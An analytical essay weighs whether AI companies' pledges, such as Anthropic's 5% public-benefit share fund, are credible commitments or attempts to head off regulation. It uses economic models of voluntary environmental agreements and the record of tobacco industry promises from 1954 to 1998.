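# Are AI companies' promises to share benefits credible, or a way to head off regulation?

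## What AI companies have promised, and two ways to read it

On October 18, 2026, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, promised 5% of its shares to a new fund for the public's benefit, provided its stockholders agreed. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, after an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the general public. The IPO raised a record $81.3 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

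Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX are among the few frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Executives at Anthropic and OpenAI have long argued that AI will do ordinary people a great deal of good, and they have promised those people a share of the profits. A legislator, journalist, investor or grant-maker who has to judge such a promise can read it in two ways. The company may mean the promise and keep it, or it may hope to calm the public for long enough that nobody passes a law or a tax that would take more.

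Outsiders found little they could measure in Anthropic's announcement. In *AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026), Brian Mittendorf, the chair in accounting at Ohio State University, called it a commitment to "yet-to-be-specified wider goals" and more an intention than an act. Phil Buchanan, president of the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the pledge but found it hard to discuss anything "so abstract". Gary Marcus, an AI expert and emeritus professor at New York University, accused the company of currying public favor while keeping control and resisting disclosure. Anthropic said it would give details of the fund's structure and governance in the coming months.

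The timing of the announcement could have more than one explanation. Lise Buyer, a partner at the IPO advisory firm Class V Group, told CNBC that it was both mandatory for a company preparing to list and good for the company's image (quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Announces 'Public Benefit Fund', Committing 5% of Its Shares*, 2026). Rao (2026), in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, counted the pledge among the frontier developers' defensive moves at a time when public reactions to AI were growing more negative.

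### The kinds of promise

AI companies have made two kinds of promises. In a benefit-sharing pledge, a company promises to pass part of its wealth, shares or products to people outside it. In a safety pledge, it promises to test, secure, disclose or hold back its models beyond what the law requires.

Cash is the simplest form of benefit-sharing. In 2026, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, committed $1 billion to building up its grantmaking. Anyone can compare a dollar pledge with the grants that follow, but the pledge doesn't grow as the company gets richer.

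A pledge of shares becomes worth more as the company grows. The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) reports that Musk has promised to give one SpaceX share "to every kid in America" in 2027. The value of such a gift depends on whether recipients can sell the share and on its price when they can.

Companies also promise cheap or free access to their products. Anthropic gives nonprofits and scientific institutions discounts on Claude. Its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the company runs activities like these discounts inside the business because they have for-profit value as well as a public benefit. That for-profit value also makes it hard to put a dollar figure on what a company gives up by offering access. A $100 discount costs the seller far less than $100 if the customer would never have paid full price, and the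 seller may even make money if the customer later becomes a paying one.

The fourth kind of promise is support for workers. Anthropic has committed $200 million to studying and addressing the economic effects of AI, including job losses. Some programs fit more than one category. Anthropic is also giving $150 million for Claude Corps, which, according to Fortune (2026), will place 1,000 fellows with nonprofits for a year to help them use AI. The program provides cash, a year of work for the fellows, and training in Anthropic's own product.

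Safety pledges go back at least to the voluntary commitments that several developers gave the White House in 2023. More recently, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on the day of the listing that the company would take as long as necessary in training and deploying its systems to be confident that they are safe and will stay under human control. Three weeks earlier, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had gone through the company's IPO filing and concluded, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), that Anthropic would bring in outside evaluators on its own but would slow frontier development only if the whole industry did. The two statements may be compatible, since holding back one's own unsafe model differs from slowing a whole field. But Amodei's speech did not mention the condition about the rest of the industry, which is why the wording of such pledges needs close reading.

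Newspapers often report policy proposals together with pledges, although a proposal is not a pledge. In April 2026, for example, OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would hold a stake in AI-driven growth across many companies and could pay the returns to the public, but the proposal does not oblige OpenAI to do anything.

### Why promising is easier than performing

All these promises face what economists call the commitment problem. A company gains from making such a promise before it is rich or regulated, and from breaking it afterwards.

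In a hypothetical example, a young company worth $10 billion promises a tenth of its shares to the public. The promise immediately attracts idealistic job applicants and earns goodwill from officials and the press. Keeping it would cost $1 billion. If breaking it would cost $5 billion in lawsuits, lost staff and lost customers, the company will keep it. But if the company grows to $1 trillion before the shares fall due, keeping the promise will cost $100 billion. Unless the penalty for default has also grown twentyfold, the company will do better by defaulting. Nobody can take back the goodwill it has already enjoyed.

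The timing of regulation adds to the problem. While a bill is pending, a company that breaks its promise risks having legislators who feel cheated pass the bill. Once the session has ended and public attention has moved on, that risk may be gone.

A stock market listing adds to the temptation. When Anthropic explained its own governance, it said a corporation's directors are under pressure because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them, and because they often receive part of their pay in shares. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Its directors can put that purpose first in a particular decision, but stockholders keep the same powers over them. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that if safety decisions hurt profits, the share price will react and investors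 will have reason to press the company. Anthropic's 5,300 employees also have a large stake, holding an estimated $232 billion of its equity between them.

A company can address this problem with a credible commitment, a promise that others can expect it to keep because breaking it would be impossible or would leave the company worse off. It could make default impossible by irrevocably handing shares to an independent trustee, or expensive by signing a contract with heavy damages. Anthropic's founders tried such a device in 2023 with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that can appoint four of the company's seven directors. Stockholders could override the trust only by a supermajority that rose over time because, as the trust's designers explained in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the need for commitment increases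 as the technology grows more powerful. Such devices usually include a way to undo them. At the time of the listing, according to NPR, the seven co-founders could dissolve the trust if they all agreed and won a majority of the shareholders' votes.

When a company backs out of a promise, it seldom looks like a broken promise, because the company can postpone, reinterpret a vague term, or let a condition go unmet. Vague promises are therefore the easiest to abandon. But vagueness can also serve an honest purpose. Anthropic set up its fund as a wholly owned limited-liability company so that it could move between different forms of giving, and Mittendorf noted that this form allows payouts to individuals that an ordinary American charity could not make. Unfortunately, the same freedom that lets a company adapt also lets it back out. This is most awkward for a sincere company, because its promises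 sound exactly like an insincere company's, and it can set itself apart only by giving up some of that freedom.

### Heading off a law

We can ask how a promise affects the law as well as whether the company will keep it. To judge the effect on the law, we first need to know the background threat: the law, lawsuit or tax that the company can expect if it promises nothing. One such threat came at the beginning of June 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a national sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, to give the public a stake in AI. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) listed the proposal beside a possible presidential order that could make developers show new models to government regulators before release. By November public stakes were an established part of the debate. In the Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss What Anthropic's IPO Means for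 the Economy* (2026), Elizabeth Wilkins raised them with four experts as one possible way of getting the gains to the public. In *Anthropic's political problem will get worse before it gets better*, Bonifacic (2026) thought Anthropic's IPO papers showed that it was worried about regulation, and with good reason.

Political preemption is a voluntary step by industry that makes a law less likely or less strict. It doesn't require a conspiracy, because legislators have little time and a pledge gives undecided ones a reason to spend it on something else.

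Federal preemption has a similar name but is a different concept. It is the legal rule by which US federal law displaces state laws. It takes effect only once Congress has legislated, and judges apply it. AI companies arguing about "preemption" nearly always mean this rule. For instance, when Anthropic announced a donation to the political group Public First Action, it said it opposed the preemption of state laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards.

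People often treat "the promise is credible" and "the promise is there to head off regulation" as rival answers. They answer different questions, so a pledge can be binding or empty, and in either case it can head off a law or leave the law's prospects alone. A rough formula for what the public gains covers all four combinations:

gain = k × B − (p₀ − p₁) × L

Here B is what the pledge would deliver, k is the chance that the company delivers it, L is what the law would be worth to the public, and p₀ and p₁ are the law's chances of passing without the pledge and with it. Suppose the pledge would deliver $2 billion a year and the law would be worth $5 billion a year. If the pledge works politically, it cuts the law's chances of passing from 60% to 10%.

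| | Heads off the law | Leaves the law's chances alone |
|---|---|---|
| Binding pledge (k = 1) | 2 − 0.5 × 5 = a loss of $0.5 billion | a gain of $2 billion |
| Empty pledge (k = 0) | 0 − 0.5 × 5 = a loss of $2.5 billion | nothing either way |

People tend to overlook the top left cell, where the company fully keeps its promise and the public still ends up slightly worse off than if the company had never made one. That result depends heavily on how likely the law was to pass. If the bill had only a 20% chance and the pledge stopped it, the public would give up an expected $1 billion but receive $2 billion, and so be better off. The result also depends on whether the law was good. Someone who thinks the bill would do more harm than good would enter L as a negative number, and stopping the bill would then count in the pledge's favor.

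A pledge can also make a law more likely to pass, by showing that a measure is affordable and giving legislators a text to copy. Some companies may want the law because it would burden their rivals more, which is a third possibility beside the two readings in the title. A company with billions in revenue can easily absorb a testing rule that costs $50 million a year, but the same rule could bankrupt a start-up. The burden can also differ between large companies, since one that already runs the tests voluntarily pays almost nothing extra when the law requires them.

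Anthropic denies this motive. In the same announcement, it said that its policies were not an attempt to hold back smaller developers and that transparency rules should apply only to companies building the most powerful models. That exemption answers the complaint about start-ups but not the concern about rivals of similar size. The condition that Mowshowitz found in the IPO filing can also be read two ways. A company that slows down alone may lose the lead to a less careful competitor, so a sincere company would want a rule that applies to everyone. A company that expected the rule to hurt its competitors most would want it too, so support for a law does not by itself show which motive a company has.

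### Five tests

Motives are very hard to see, so the five tests below rely on things that leave a record. They work best in the order given.

1. The timing test asks which law was near when the company made the pledge, and whether the pledge changed that law's prospects.
2. The delivery test asks what happened that would not have happened without the pledge.
3. The cost test asks what the pledge costs the company, and whether the cost falls now or later.
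4. The enforcement test asks who can compel performance, for what remedy, and who can change the terms.
5. The conduct test asks whether the company's lobbying and political spending fit its pledge.

Timing comes first because it identifies the law to measure everything else against. Delivery comes second because a record of performance outweighs any argument about incentives. A new pledge has no such record, so a reader has to skip to cost and return to delivery in a year or two. Cost comes before enforcement because a company will keep a promise that costs it nothing whether or not anyone can sue, and enforcement starts to matter only when keeping the promise is expensive. Conduct comes last because lobbying is easy to misread in isolation. A company may oppose a bill in bad faith or because the bill is bad, and it is easier to tell which after learning what the company offered instead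 and who could hold it to that offer.

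## Does the promise stand in the way of a law?

The first part of the timing test is easy, since anyone can look up which bills were pending on the day of a pledge. It is much harder to tell whether the pledge changed a bill's prospects, because nobody can observe what legislators would have done without it. Economists have worked on this problem since the 1990s, mostly by studying polluters. A polluter that promises to emit less than the law allows is in much the same position as a frontier developer that promises to test its models or share its wealth. Both take on a cost that no law requires, and both may avoid a larger one later.

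### Doing just enough to prevent a campaign

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) starts from the fact that ordinary citizens who want a law have to find one another, raise money and lobby, perhaps for years. In the model, a company first decides how much pollution to clean up voluntarily. Citizens see the result and decide whether a campaign is still worth the money and effort. If they go ahead, they and the company both lobby over the law. The company can foresee all this, so it may clean up just enough to make a campaign not worthwhile.

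*Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2004), a later paper by two of the three economists, uses a simpler version of the model, in which a bill has a fixed chance of passing once a campaign begins. In one simulated case, with the paper's figures multiplied by 100 and read as millions of dollars, the law would require 50 units of clean-up, and an environmental group values each unit at $1 million. A campaign would cost the group $17 million and succeed 90% of the time. Each additional unit of clean-up costs the industry more than the last, so 50 units cost $25 million but 31 units cost less than $10 million.

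If the industry does nothing, the group campaigns and can expect to gain $28 million (0.9 × 50 − 17). The industry can expect to pay $22.5 million (0.9 × 25).

Now suppose the industry voluntarily cleans up 31.1 units. A law would add only 18.9 more, and a 90% chance of getting those is worth $17 million to the group, which is what the campaign would cost. The group doesn't campaign, and it gets $31.1 million in benefits instead of the $28 million it could have expected from campaigning. The industry pays $9.7 million instead of $22.5 million. Both sides are better off, even though the clean-up falls well short of the 50 units the law would require.

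The group gains even though the industry is trying to do as little as possible, because the industry cannot undo its clean-up. If the group campaigned and lost, it would still have the 31.1 units, so campaigning is less risky and the industry has to offer more to prevent it. Maxwell and colleagues find that self-regulation of this kind can leave everyone better off once the costs of political influence are included. Much of the gain is money not spent on a political fight.

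This result assumes that the clean-up is real and permanent, that the citizens know what they are getting and what the law would have given them, and that they are the people the law would benefit. Many corporate pledges don't meet these assumptions. A promise of future shares, for example, is neither real nor permanent until the shares change hands. Citizens who decide not to campaign have presumably judged that they are better off, but a legislator who drops a bill after reading a press release makes that judgment for other people.

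How much of the campaign remains also matters. If the group has already spent its $17 million, carrying on is worth at least $45 million to it, and 31 units are no longer a fair price for stopping. A pledge can therefore spare everyone a fight if it comes before anyone has organized, but saves very little if it comes a week before the vote.

Maxwell and colleagues measured the threat of regulation by the growth in conservation group membership, and found that firms cut their releases of toxic chemicals when the threat rose. This is good evidence that companies act with possible laws in mind, but weaker evidence that their actions prevented any laws.

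### Pledges made when no law is near

One would expect companies to volunteer most when a law is close. The model gives a stranger answer. Take the same industry, but let the campaign cost only $5 million, and vary the chance that a bill passes once the campaign begins:

| Chance that the bill passes | Clean-up needed to prevent a campaign | Cost of that clean-up | Expected cost of doing nothing | Cheaper choice |
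|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 16.7 units | $2.8 million | $3.75 million | volunteer |
| 50% | 40 units | $16 million | $12.5 million | wait |
| 80% | 43.75 units | $19.1 million | $20 million | volunteer |

When the bill is unlikely to pass, a small voluntary step by the industry is enough to keep the group from campaigning for it. When it is very likely to pass, the industry has to do more, but this still costs less than complying with the law. In between, the industry prefers to risk the law rather than act voluntarily. Lyon and Maxwell suggest that voluntary action on an issue may therefore come in an early burst, followed by a quiet period and then a second burst as legislation becomes likely.

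Their real-world example is climate policy in the early 2000s. The Bush administration rejected mandatory limits on greenhouse gases, but 28 large companies still formed the Chicago Climate Exchange and committed to cutting emissions by 4% by 2006. The model shows that the absence of a bill is a poor reason to rule out that these companies were trying to prevent a law, though it doesn't prove that they were.

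An industry's uncertainty about how easily its opponents could organize can also raise or lower its voluntary effort. In one simulation, an industry that became less sure raised its effort by about a sixth, to be safe. In another, where preventing every possible campaign was too expensive, it cut its effort by about an eighth.

### Bargaining under a threat

Companies often make deals with the government instead of acting alone. Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, asked whether such deals are good or bad for the environment. In a companion paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), they modeled a regulator and a polluter who negotiate under a background threat of legislation. They found that with a single firm, some agreement always exists that benefits both sides, and that a more likely law generally brings more clean-up. If the law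 is likely enough, the agreement can reach the level of clean-up that is best for society, but this isn't guaranteed.

A firm that faces a 40% chance of a $100 million law will accept any deal that costs it less than $40 million. If the chance falls to 10%, it won't accept anything above $10 million. The public is therefore in the strongest position while the bill still has a good chance of passing. *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* (Segerson, 2018), a later review of this research, cites several scholars who think that voluntary approaches work best alongside a strong threat of regulation. Governments have sometimes given up that threat anyway. Böhringer and Rutherford report that campaigns for voluntary agreements led several rich countries to suspend planned taxes on carbon dioxide.

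### A worked example

Suppose a law would cost a company $100 million and be worth $70 million to the public. The other $30 million is lost to paperwork and clumsy rules. The law has a 40% chance of passing. The company then pledges to give the public $25 million, and the chance falls to 10%.

The pledge is a good deal for the company because it lowers its expected loss from 40 to 35. The company expects to lose 40% of 100 without the pledge, and 10% of 100 plus the promised 25 with it.

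Whether the public gains from the pledge depends on the share of it, d, that the company pays. Without the pledge, the public can expect 40% of 70, or 28. With it, the public can expect 25d from the company and 10% of 70, or 7, from the law. The public gains only if 25d + 7 is more than 28, which means that d must be more than 21/25, or 84%.

| Share of the pledge that the company pays | Public can expect | Company can expect to lose |
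|---|---|---|
| No pledge made | 28 | 40 |
| 100% | 32 | 35 |
| 84% | 28 | 31 |
| 50% | 19.5 | 22.5 |
| 0% | 7 | 10 |

If the company keeps 50% of its pledge, the public is 8.5 worse off than if the company had promised nothing and the public had relied on the bill, which might not have passed. The company is 17.5 better off.

The example also shows when a fair deal is possible. A pledge that cuts the law's chance of passing by 30 percentage points saves the company an expected 30 and costs the public an expected 21. Any pledge between 21 and 30 leaves both better off if the company pays in full. This is possible only because the law is wasteful, costing the company more than it benefits the public. If the same law were worth 150 to the public, the pledge would cost the public 45, and no company would pay that much to save 30. So a company that offers its pledge as a better alternative to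 a law owes its audience some argument that the law, or a political fight over it, would waste money.

The table leaves out the possibility that legislators will revive the law if the company doesn't pay. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, includes this in his model. Almost all voluntary agreements are legally non-binding, so the government's only punishment for a broken one is to revive the law. The company will keep its word only if doing so costs less than the future law and the lobbying that would come with it, both discounted because they lie in the future. Glachant points out that a company may sign an agreement it doesn't intend to keep, simply to postpone legislation.

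In the example, suppose the law could return only after two years, and the company counts a cost two years away at 80% of its face value. It will pay the 25 only if defaulting would raise the law's chances by at least 31 percentage points, since 0.8 × 100 × 0.31 is about 25. An increase that large is unlikely once the legislature has moved on to other business.

Lobbying makes this worse, because a company that can water down a law can also water down its own punishment for breaking the agreement. Glachant finds that a non-binding agreement never achieves the best outcome for society but can still beat legislation. This happens when the legislature resists lobbying and the company cares about the future, because the threat of legislation then makes the company keep the agreement. It can also happen when neither is true, because the law would be so weak. Delay also does harm, even when the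 company eventually acts. Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, find that self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays.

### Do voluntary steps really weaken support for a law?

The worked example simply assumed that a pledge could cut a law's chances from 40% to 10%. The best direct evidence that pledges have any such effect comes from *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018). The paper reports experiments on voters, environmental activists and government officials, the people whose demands put a law on the agenda. The experiments tested how each group responded when companies set up voluntary environmental programs. The conservation group Audubon helped with the activist study.

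Relatively modest programs made voters, activists and officials less inclined to seek stricter government rules. The voters' reaction is perhaps unsurprising, since few of them follow environmental policy closely. The activists' and officials' reaction is more striking because they have more reason to ask whether a program is any good. Writing for the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2019), Malhotra explained that companies may be signaling that they are already working on the problem and that onerous regulation is unnecessary.

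The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. If the same is true of AI, a joint promise, like the one several developers made to the White House in 2023, would reduce demand for a law more than a pledge from one company. A legislator who hears that Anthropic will give away 5% of its shares can still ask what other developers will do.

Getting every company to join is hard, however, because blocking a law benefits the companies that promised nothing as much as those that paid. Segerson and Miceli found that this free-riding can make an agreement less likely. Suppose five companies would each save 30 if a bill failed, and stopping it takes pledges worth 60 in total. No company would pay 60 alone, but three might pay 20 each, and the other two would save 30 without paying anything. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2000) similarly finds,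 in a model where an industry faces an emissions tax, that a subgroup of firms has an incentive to take part despite the free-riding. An industry could therefore still be heading off a law even if only some of its companies make promises.

I don't think the experiments measure how much a pledge reduces a bill's chances of passing. They record what people tell researchers about a policy, but a vote in a legislature also depends on party leaders, donors and the calendar. People may also react to voluntary action by companies in different ways. Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, studied practices such as selling cage-free eggs, and began from the hypothesis that support for a law falls because people think companies are managing the problem well enough. But someone who sees a supermarket switch to cage-free eggs and stay in business might also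 conclude that every supermarket could do it.

### When a promise invites a law

Denicolò (2008), in *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance*, develops that last idea into a theory. "Overcompliance" means doing more than the law requires. In his model, the government would like to ban a dirty technology but doesn't know how expensive the clean one is. Two companies do know, and one of them can use the clean technology more cheaply than its rival. That company switches before any law requires it. The government concludes that the switch must be affordable and makes it compulsory, so the rival has to switch too, at greater expense.

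The early mover can profit from this even though its own costs rise, a strategy economists call raising rivals' costs. Denicolò gives an example in which the highest price any customer would pay is 1 and the dirty technology costs nothing to run. Suppose the clean technology costs the efficient company 0.125 per unit and its rival 0.375. His formulas imply that the law raises the efficient company's profit by about 27% and cuts its rival's by about 86%, because customers move from the rival to the efficient company.

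Switching early still costs the efficient company about 44% of its profit until the law passes, because its rival uses the cheap, dirty technology. It will switch only if the period after the law matters enough to it, in this example at least 1.65 times as much as the period before. The theory also requires that the company gain from the law overall, that the law be worth having only if the clean technology is cheap, and that the government be doubtful enough that it wouldn't have acted without the signal. Denicolò calls these conditions restrictive.

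He offers two cases that seem to fit. In 1992 California adopted new gasoline rules that the industry association strongly opposed but Arco, the largest firm, supported. Arco had developed a cleaner gasoline in the 1980s and asked the state to base its standards on that product. The market became more concentrated afterwards. DuPont left an alliance of producers of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer, and began lobbying for tighter rules on them in the mid-1980s. It held patents on the substitutes and gained substantial market power when the rules came in.

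A law that follows such a signal may be good or bad for the public. Denicolò shows that a company with high costs will sometimes imitate one with low costs if it stands to gain enough. The government may then impose a rule whose costs exceed its benefits.

I think this explanation suits safety pledges better than benefit-sharing pledges. Outsiders don't know what it costs to test a frontier model thoroughly or secure it against theft, so they learn something about the cost when a company does these things. Giving away 5% of a company's shares has a known cost, so while the gift might show that investors will tolerate it, a government would learn little about technology from it.

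Signaling and political preemption can look identical when a company announces a pledge, but they differ in what the company wants to happen next. As Denicolò notes, a company engaged in preemption would most like the stricter law never to pass, while a company engaged in signaling may welcome the law and even lobby for it. Later events are a less reliable guide. If a law passes after a pledge, the pledge may have invited it, failed to preempt it, or partly preempted it by making it milder.

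### What to look for

The first step is to put the pledge on the same timeline as the bill's hearings and votes and the company's fundraising, product launches and scandals. Anthropic's announcement came after the Sanders wealth-fund proposal and shortly before the company's listing, so the date alone fits both a political motive and a financial one. The pledge's due date also matters. If a company promises to act a year after the legislative session ends, legislators have to decide before they can see whether it keeps its promise.

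The next step is to compare the wording of the pledge with that of the bill. If a bill would require yearly outside audits, with fines for failure, and a company promises yearly audits by its own staff, the shared subject suggests that the company wrote the pledge with the bill in mind. The difference in strength shows what it hoped to avoid. A pledge on a subject that no bill covers is harder to explain this way, although it could still draw attention away from the subjects that bills do cover.

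The strongest sign that a promise is meant to stand in the way of a law is that the company explicitly asks the government to hold off. It might do so in testimony, in a letter to a committee or in the pledge itself, often by claiming that legislation would now be premature or unnecessary. An industry can also ask without saying so, by writing a code that covers the same ground as a coming rule, as American tobacco companies did with their advertising code in the 1960s.

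The evidence that the pledge worked has to come from what legislators do, not from these signs. A sponsor who withdraws a bill and cites the pledge is strong evidence, and so is an amendment that replaces a duty with a reference to voluntary standards. If the bill had lost its majority before the announcement, the pledge probably changed little. Each AI bill now before Congress and the state legislatures needs the same check, since a pledge may weaken one bill and have no effect on another.

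The most common mistake is to infer from timing alone that a company made a promise to head off a law. Companies act voluntarily for many reasons, and several of them grow stronger when the threat of a law does. Innes and Sam (2008) list some for polluters: deterring lobbying for tighter standards, bringing about standards that hurt rivals, avoiding liability, heading off boycotts and attracting fewer inspections. A chemical spill would give a company all of these reasons at once. The opposite mistake is to conclude that a company wasn't trying to head off a law because no bill was pending, when a small early gesture may be the cheapest way to prevent one.

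Often nobody can say how far a pledge reduced a law's chances, but we can still work out how large the reduction would have to be for the public to lose. In the worked example, a pledge of 25 paid in full makes up for a drop of 36 percentage points in the chances of a law worth 70. If the company pays only half, the pledge makes up for 18 points. A bill that never had more than a 10% chance can't lose 18 points, so the public would gain even from the half-kept pledge. It would be rash to assume the same for a bill that was one vote short of passing.

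## Tobacco companies' promises, 1954 to 1998

American tobacco companies made public promises for more than forty years, and lawsuits in the 1990s forced them to hand over their internal documents. Researchers can now compare the promises with what executives were writing to one another at the time. Nobody outside the frontier developers can yet do the same for AI.

### The "Frank Statement" of 1954

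By the end of 1953, several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer. That December, the heads of the largest tobacco companies met the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton at the Plaza Hotel in New York to plan a response. On January 4, 1954, the industry published a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in more than 400 newspapers. The industry hoped to reach 43 million Americans, according to court papers quoted in *TIRC Announced*.

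The companies disputed the cancer research and said they believed their products were harmless. They also accepted people's health as a responsibility that came before every other business consideration. They then made three more specific pledges, in the text that PBS reproduced. They would pay for research "into all phases of tobacco use and health" and set up a joint body, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. A scientist "of unimpeachable integrity and national repute" would run the committee's research, with advice from scientists who had no stake in the industry.

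The companies would probably have passed the delivery test a few years later. The committee had a scientific director and an advisory board, and it published annual reports. But Hill & Knowlton ran it from one floor below its own offices in the Empire State Building, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*. The companies had also promised only research, and they never said what they would do if it showed that cigarettes cause cancer.

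In 1999 the US Department of Justice sued the companies under a racketeering law that Congress had written mainly for organized crime. According to *The United States Government's Racketeering Lawsuit against the Cigarette Industry* (Gottlieb, Sweda and Guardino, 2005), the government claimed that the Frank Statement falsely described the medical evidence as weak and the research as independent. The companies replied that they had meant their pledges and had kept them.

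In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.*, the trial judge, Kessler (2006), found that the companies had carried out a scheme to defraud smokers in most of the areas the government alleged. She found that they began a joint campaign in the 1950s to deny the link between smoking and disease, although they acknowledged it in their own documents. She also found that scientists did not reach a consensus until 1964. A company could therefore have honestly said in 1954 that the question was still open, but it could not honestly deny evidence that its staff acknowledged in private. Her findings on the research body cover its science, its public relations work, and "special projects" in which the industry's lawyers took part.

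This judgment came 52 years after the advertisement, and the remedy was weak. The government had sought an estimated $280 billion of the companies' revenue, but in 2005 an appeals court ruled that the racketeering law allowed only remedies aimed at future violations, so the companies kept the money. Kessler instead ordered them to publish corrective statements. In 2009 the appeals court upheld most of her order and the liability of every defendant except two defunct industry bodies, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA*. After further appeals, the statements ran in 2017 and 2018, more than 60 years after the advertisement, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*. *Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults* reports that about 41% of American adults saw them.

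### The advertising code of 1964

No bill was close to passing when the companies published the Frank Statement, but ten years later they faced a definite threat of regulation. In January 1964, a committee advising the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking was a health hazard. In March, the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, held hearings on whether to require warnings. Within a month, the industry announced a voluntary advertising code. The reference publisher EBSCO describes the code as a signal to Congress and the public that the industry wanted to regulate itself and that the commission was in its way.

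Nine companies joined an advertising code and agreed not to aim advertisements at people under 21 or make positive health claims. They hired Robert Meyner, a former governor of New Jersey, to enforce it. The administrator was required to have no connection with the industry, and could veto any advertisement and fine a company up to $100,000.

This enforcement was serious on paper, but the nine companies had chosen Meyner themselves, and the fine was small next to their sales. Time's *Tobacco* reported that the companies shipped 44 billion cigarettes, or 2.2 billion packs, in April 1964. A company with a tenth of that market could have covered the maximum fine with about a twentieth of a cent from each pack it shipped that month.

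Despite the code, the commission concluded in June that cigarette advertising was deceptive and that advertisers had a duty to warn the public (National Commission on Marihuana and Drug Abuse, *History of Tobacco Regulation*). It issued a rule requiring a health warning on packs and in advertisements, with the labels due in January 1965.

Congress then replaced that rule with a milder law. The Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965 required every pack to carry the words "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health". EBSCO's *Federal Law Requires Cigarette Warning Labels* notes that some of the proposed alternatives were more severe. The act required no warning in advertisements and barred the commission from requiring one until July 1, 1969. It also preempted state law, so states could not require their own warnings in advertisements or on packs.

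This looks like partial political preemption. The companies had promised to clean up their advertising, and that was the part Congress left alone. But they were also lobbying, and nobody can separate the effect of the code from that of the lobbying. Tobacco-state legislators might have voted for the same act even if the companies had never hired Meyner.

The ban on stricter rules was due to expire in July 1969, so Congress had to take up the question again. By then, public opinion and parts of the government were much more hostile to smoking. Post office trucks were carrying posters that read "100,000 Doctors Have Quit Smoking", according to the Schaffer Library of Drug Policy. On April 1, 1970, President Nixon signed a law banning cigarette advertisements from television and radio (History.com, *President Nixon signs legislation banning cigarette ads on TV and radio*, 2009). If Congress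 had blocked the commission and the states permanently, the industry would have had much less reason to fear further legislation.

### Teaching children not to smoke

From the 1980s, tobacco companies paid for programs to discourage children from smoking. Landman, Ling and Glantz (2002), in *Tobacco industry youth smoking prevention programs*, studied nearly 500 internal industry documents to find out why.

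In the mid-1980s the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, asked its lobbyists to rate the value of youth anti-smoking programs as a legislative tool. In a 1991 document, Philip Morris planned to judge its own youth programs by whether legislatures introduced and passed fewer restrictions on its sales and marketing, and whether they passed laws that favored the industry. UCSF's *Tobacco industry youth anti-smoking programs designed to promote the industry, study shows* (2002) reports that researchers found no sign that any company had checked whether fewer children smoked.

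The programs' content fits this purpose. They often presented smoking as a choice for adults, and the researchers found no evidence that they ever discussed addiction or other dangers. The Tobacco Institute hoped that the "adult choice" theme "might prevent or delay further regulation of the tobacco industry." *Harmful Marketing*, a 2025 paper, describes a related campaign that supposedly encouraged parents to keep their children from smoking. The industry ran it in states considering limits on marketing to young people, and won endorsements from doctors and legislators. According to the paper, the industry never meant the campaign to reach parents and used it to reassure political leaders that they did not need to regulate tobacco marketing.

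These documents are unusually good evidence of the industry's motives but weaker evidence of the programs' effects, because a lobbyist asked to rate a program's usefulness has reasons to overstate it. Landman and colleagues report that the industry used the programs to fight taxes, smoking bans and marketing restrictions around the world, but no archive can show how many more laws would have passed without them.

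Researchers had a good opportunity to study whether the programs reduced smoking, because two different campaigns overlapped. Philip Morris ran a national television campaign called "Think. Don't Smoke" from 1998 to 2002, in which well-behaved teenagers explained why they didn't smoke. In February 2000 an independent body, the American Legacy Foundation, launched a rival campaign called "truth", in which rebellious teenagers attacked the tobacco industry for its marketing and for the number of people it killed.

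*Getting to the Truth* (Farrelly, Davis and Yarsevich, 2002) describes two national telephone surveys of people aged 12 to 24. The first covered 6,897 people just before the "truth" campaign began, and the second covered 10,692 about ten months into it. Roughly half of those approached took part. In the second survey, 75% of 12- to 17-year-olds remembered a specific "truth" advertisement and 66% remembered one from Philip Morris, so both campaigns had reached a large audience.

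A journal article from the same research compared the campaigns' effects. The Communication Initiative's *Getting to the Truth* reports that attitudes central to the "truth" campaign shifted by 6.6% to 26.4% between the two surveys, in the direction its makers wanted. Teenagers who had seen the Philip Morris advertisements were less likely to believe that cigarette companies lie about health risks and more likely to intend to smoke within a year.

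There are two reasons to be cautious about the survey results. Teenagers who already liked the idea of smoking may have been more likely to remember the Philip Morris advertisements, in which case the advertisements didn't change their minds. The foundation behind "truth" also sponsored the surveys, so it was judging its own campaign against a competitor's.

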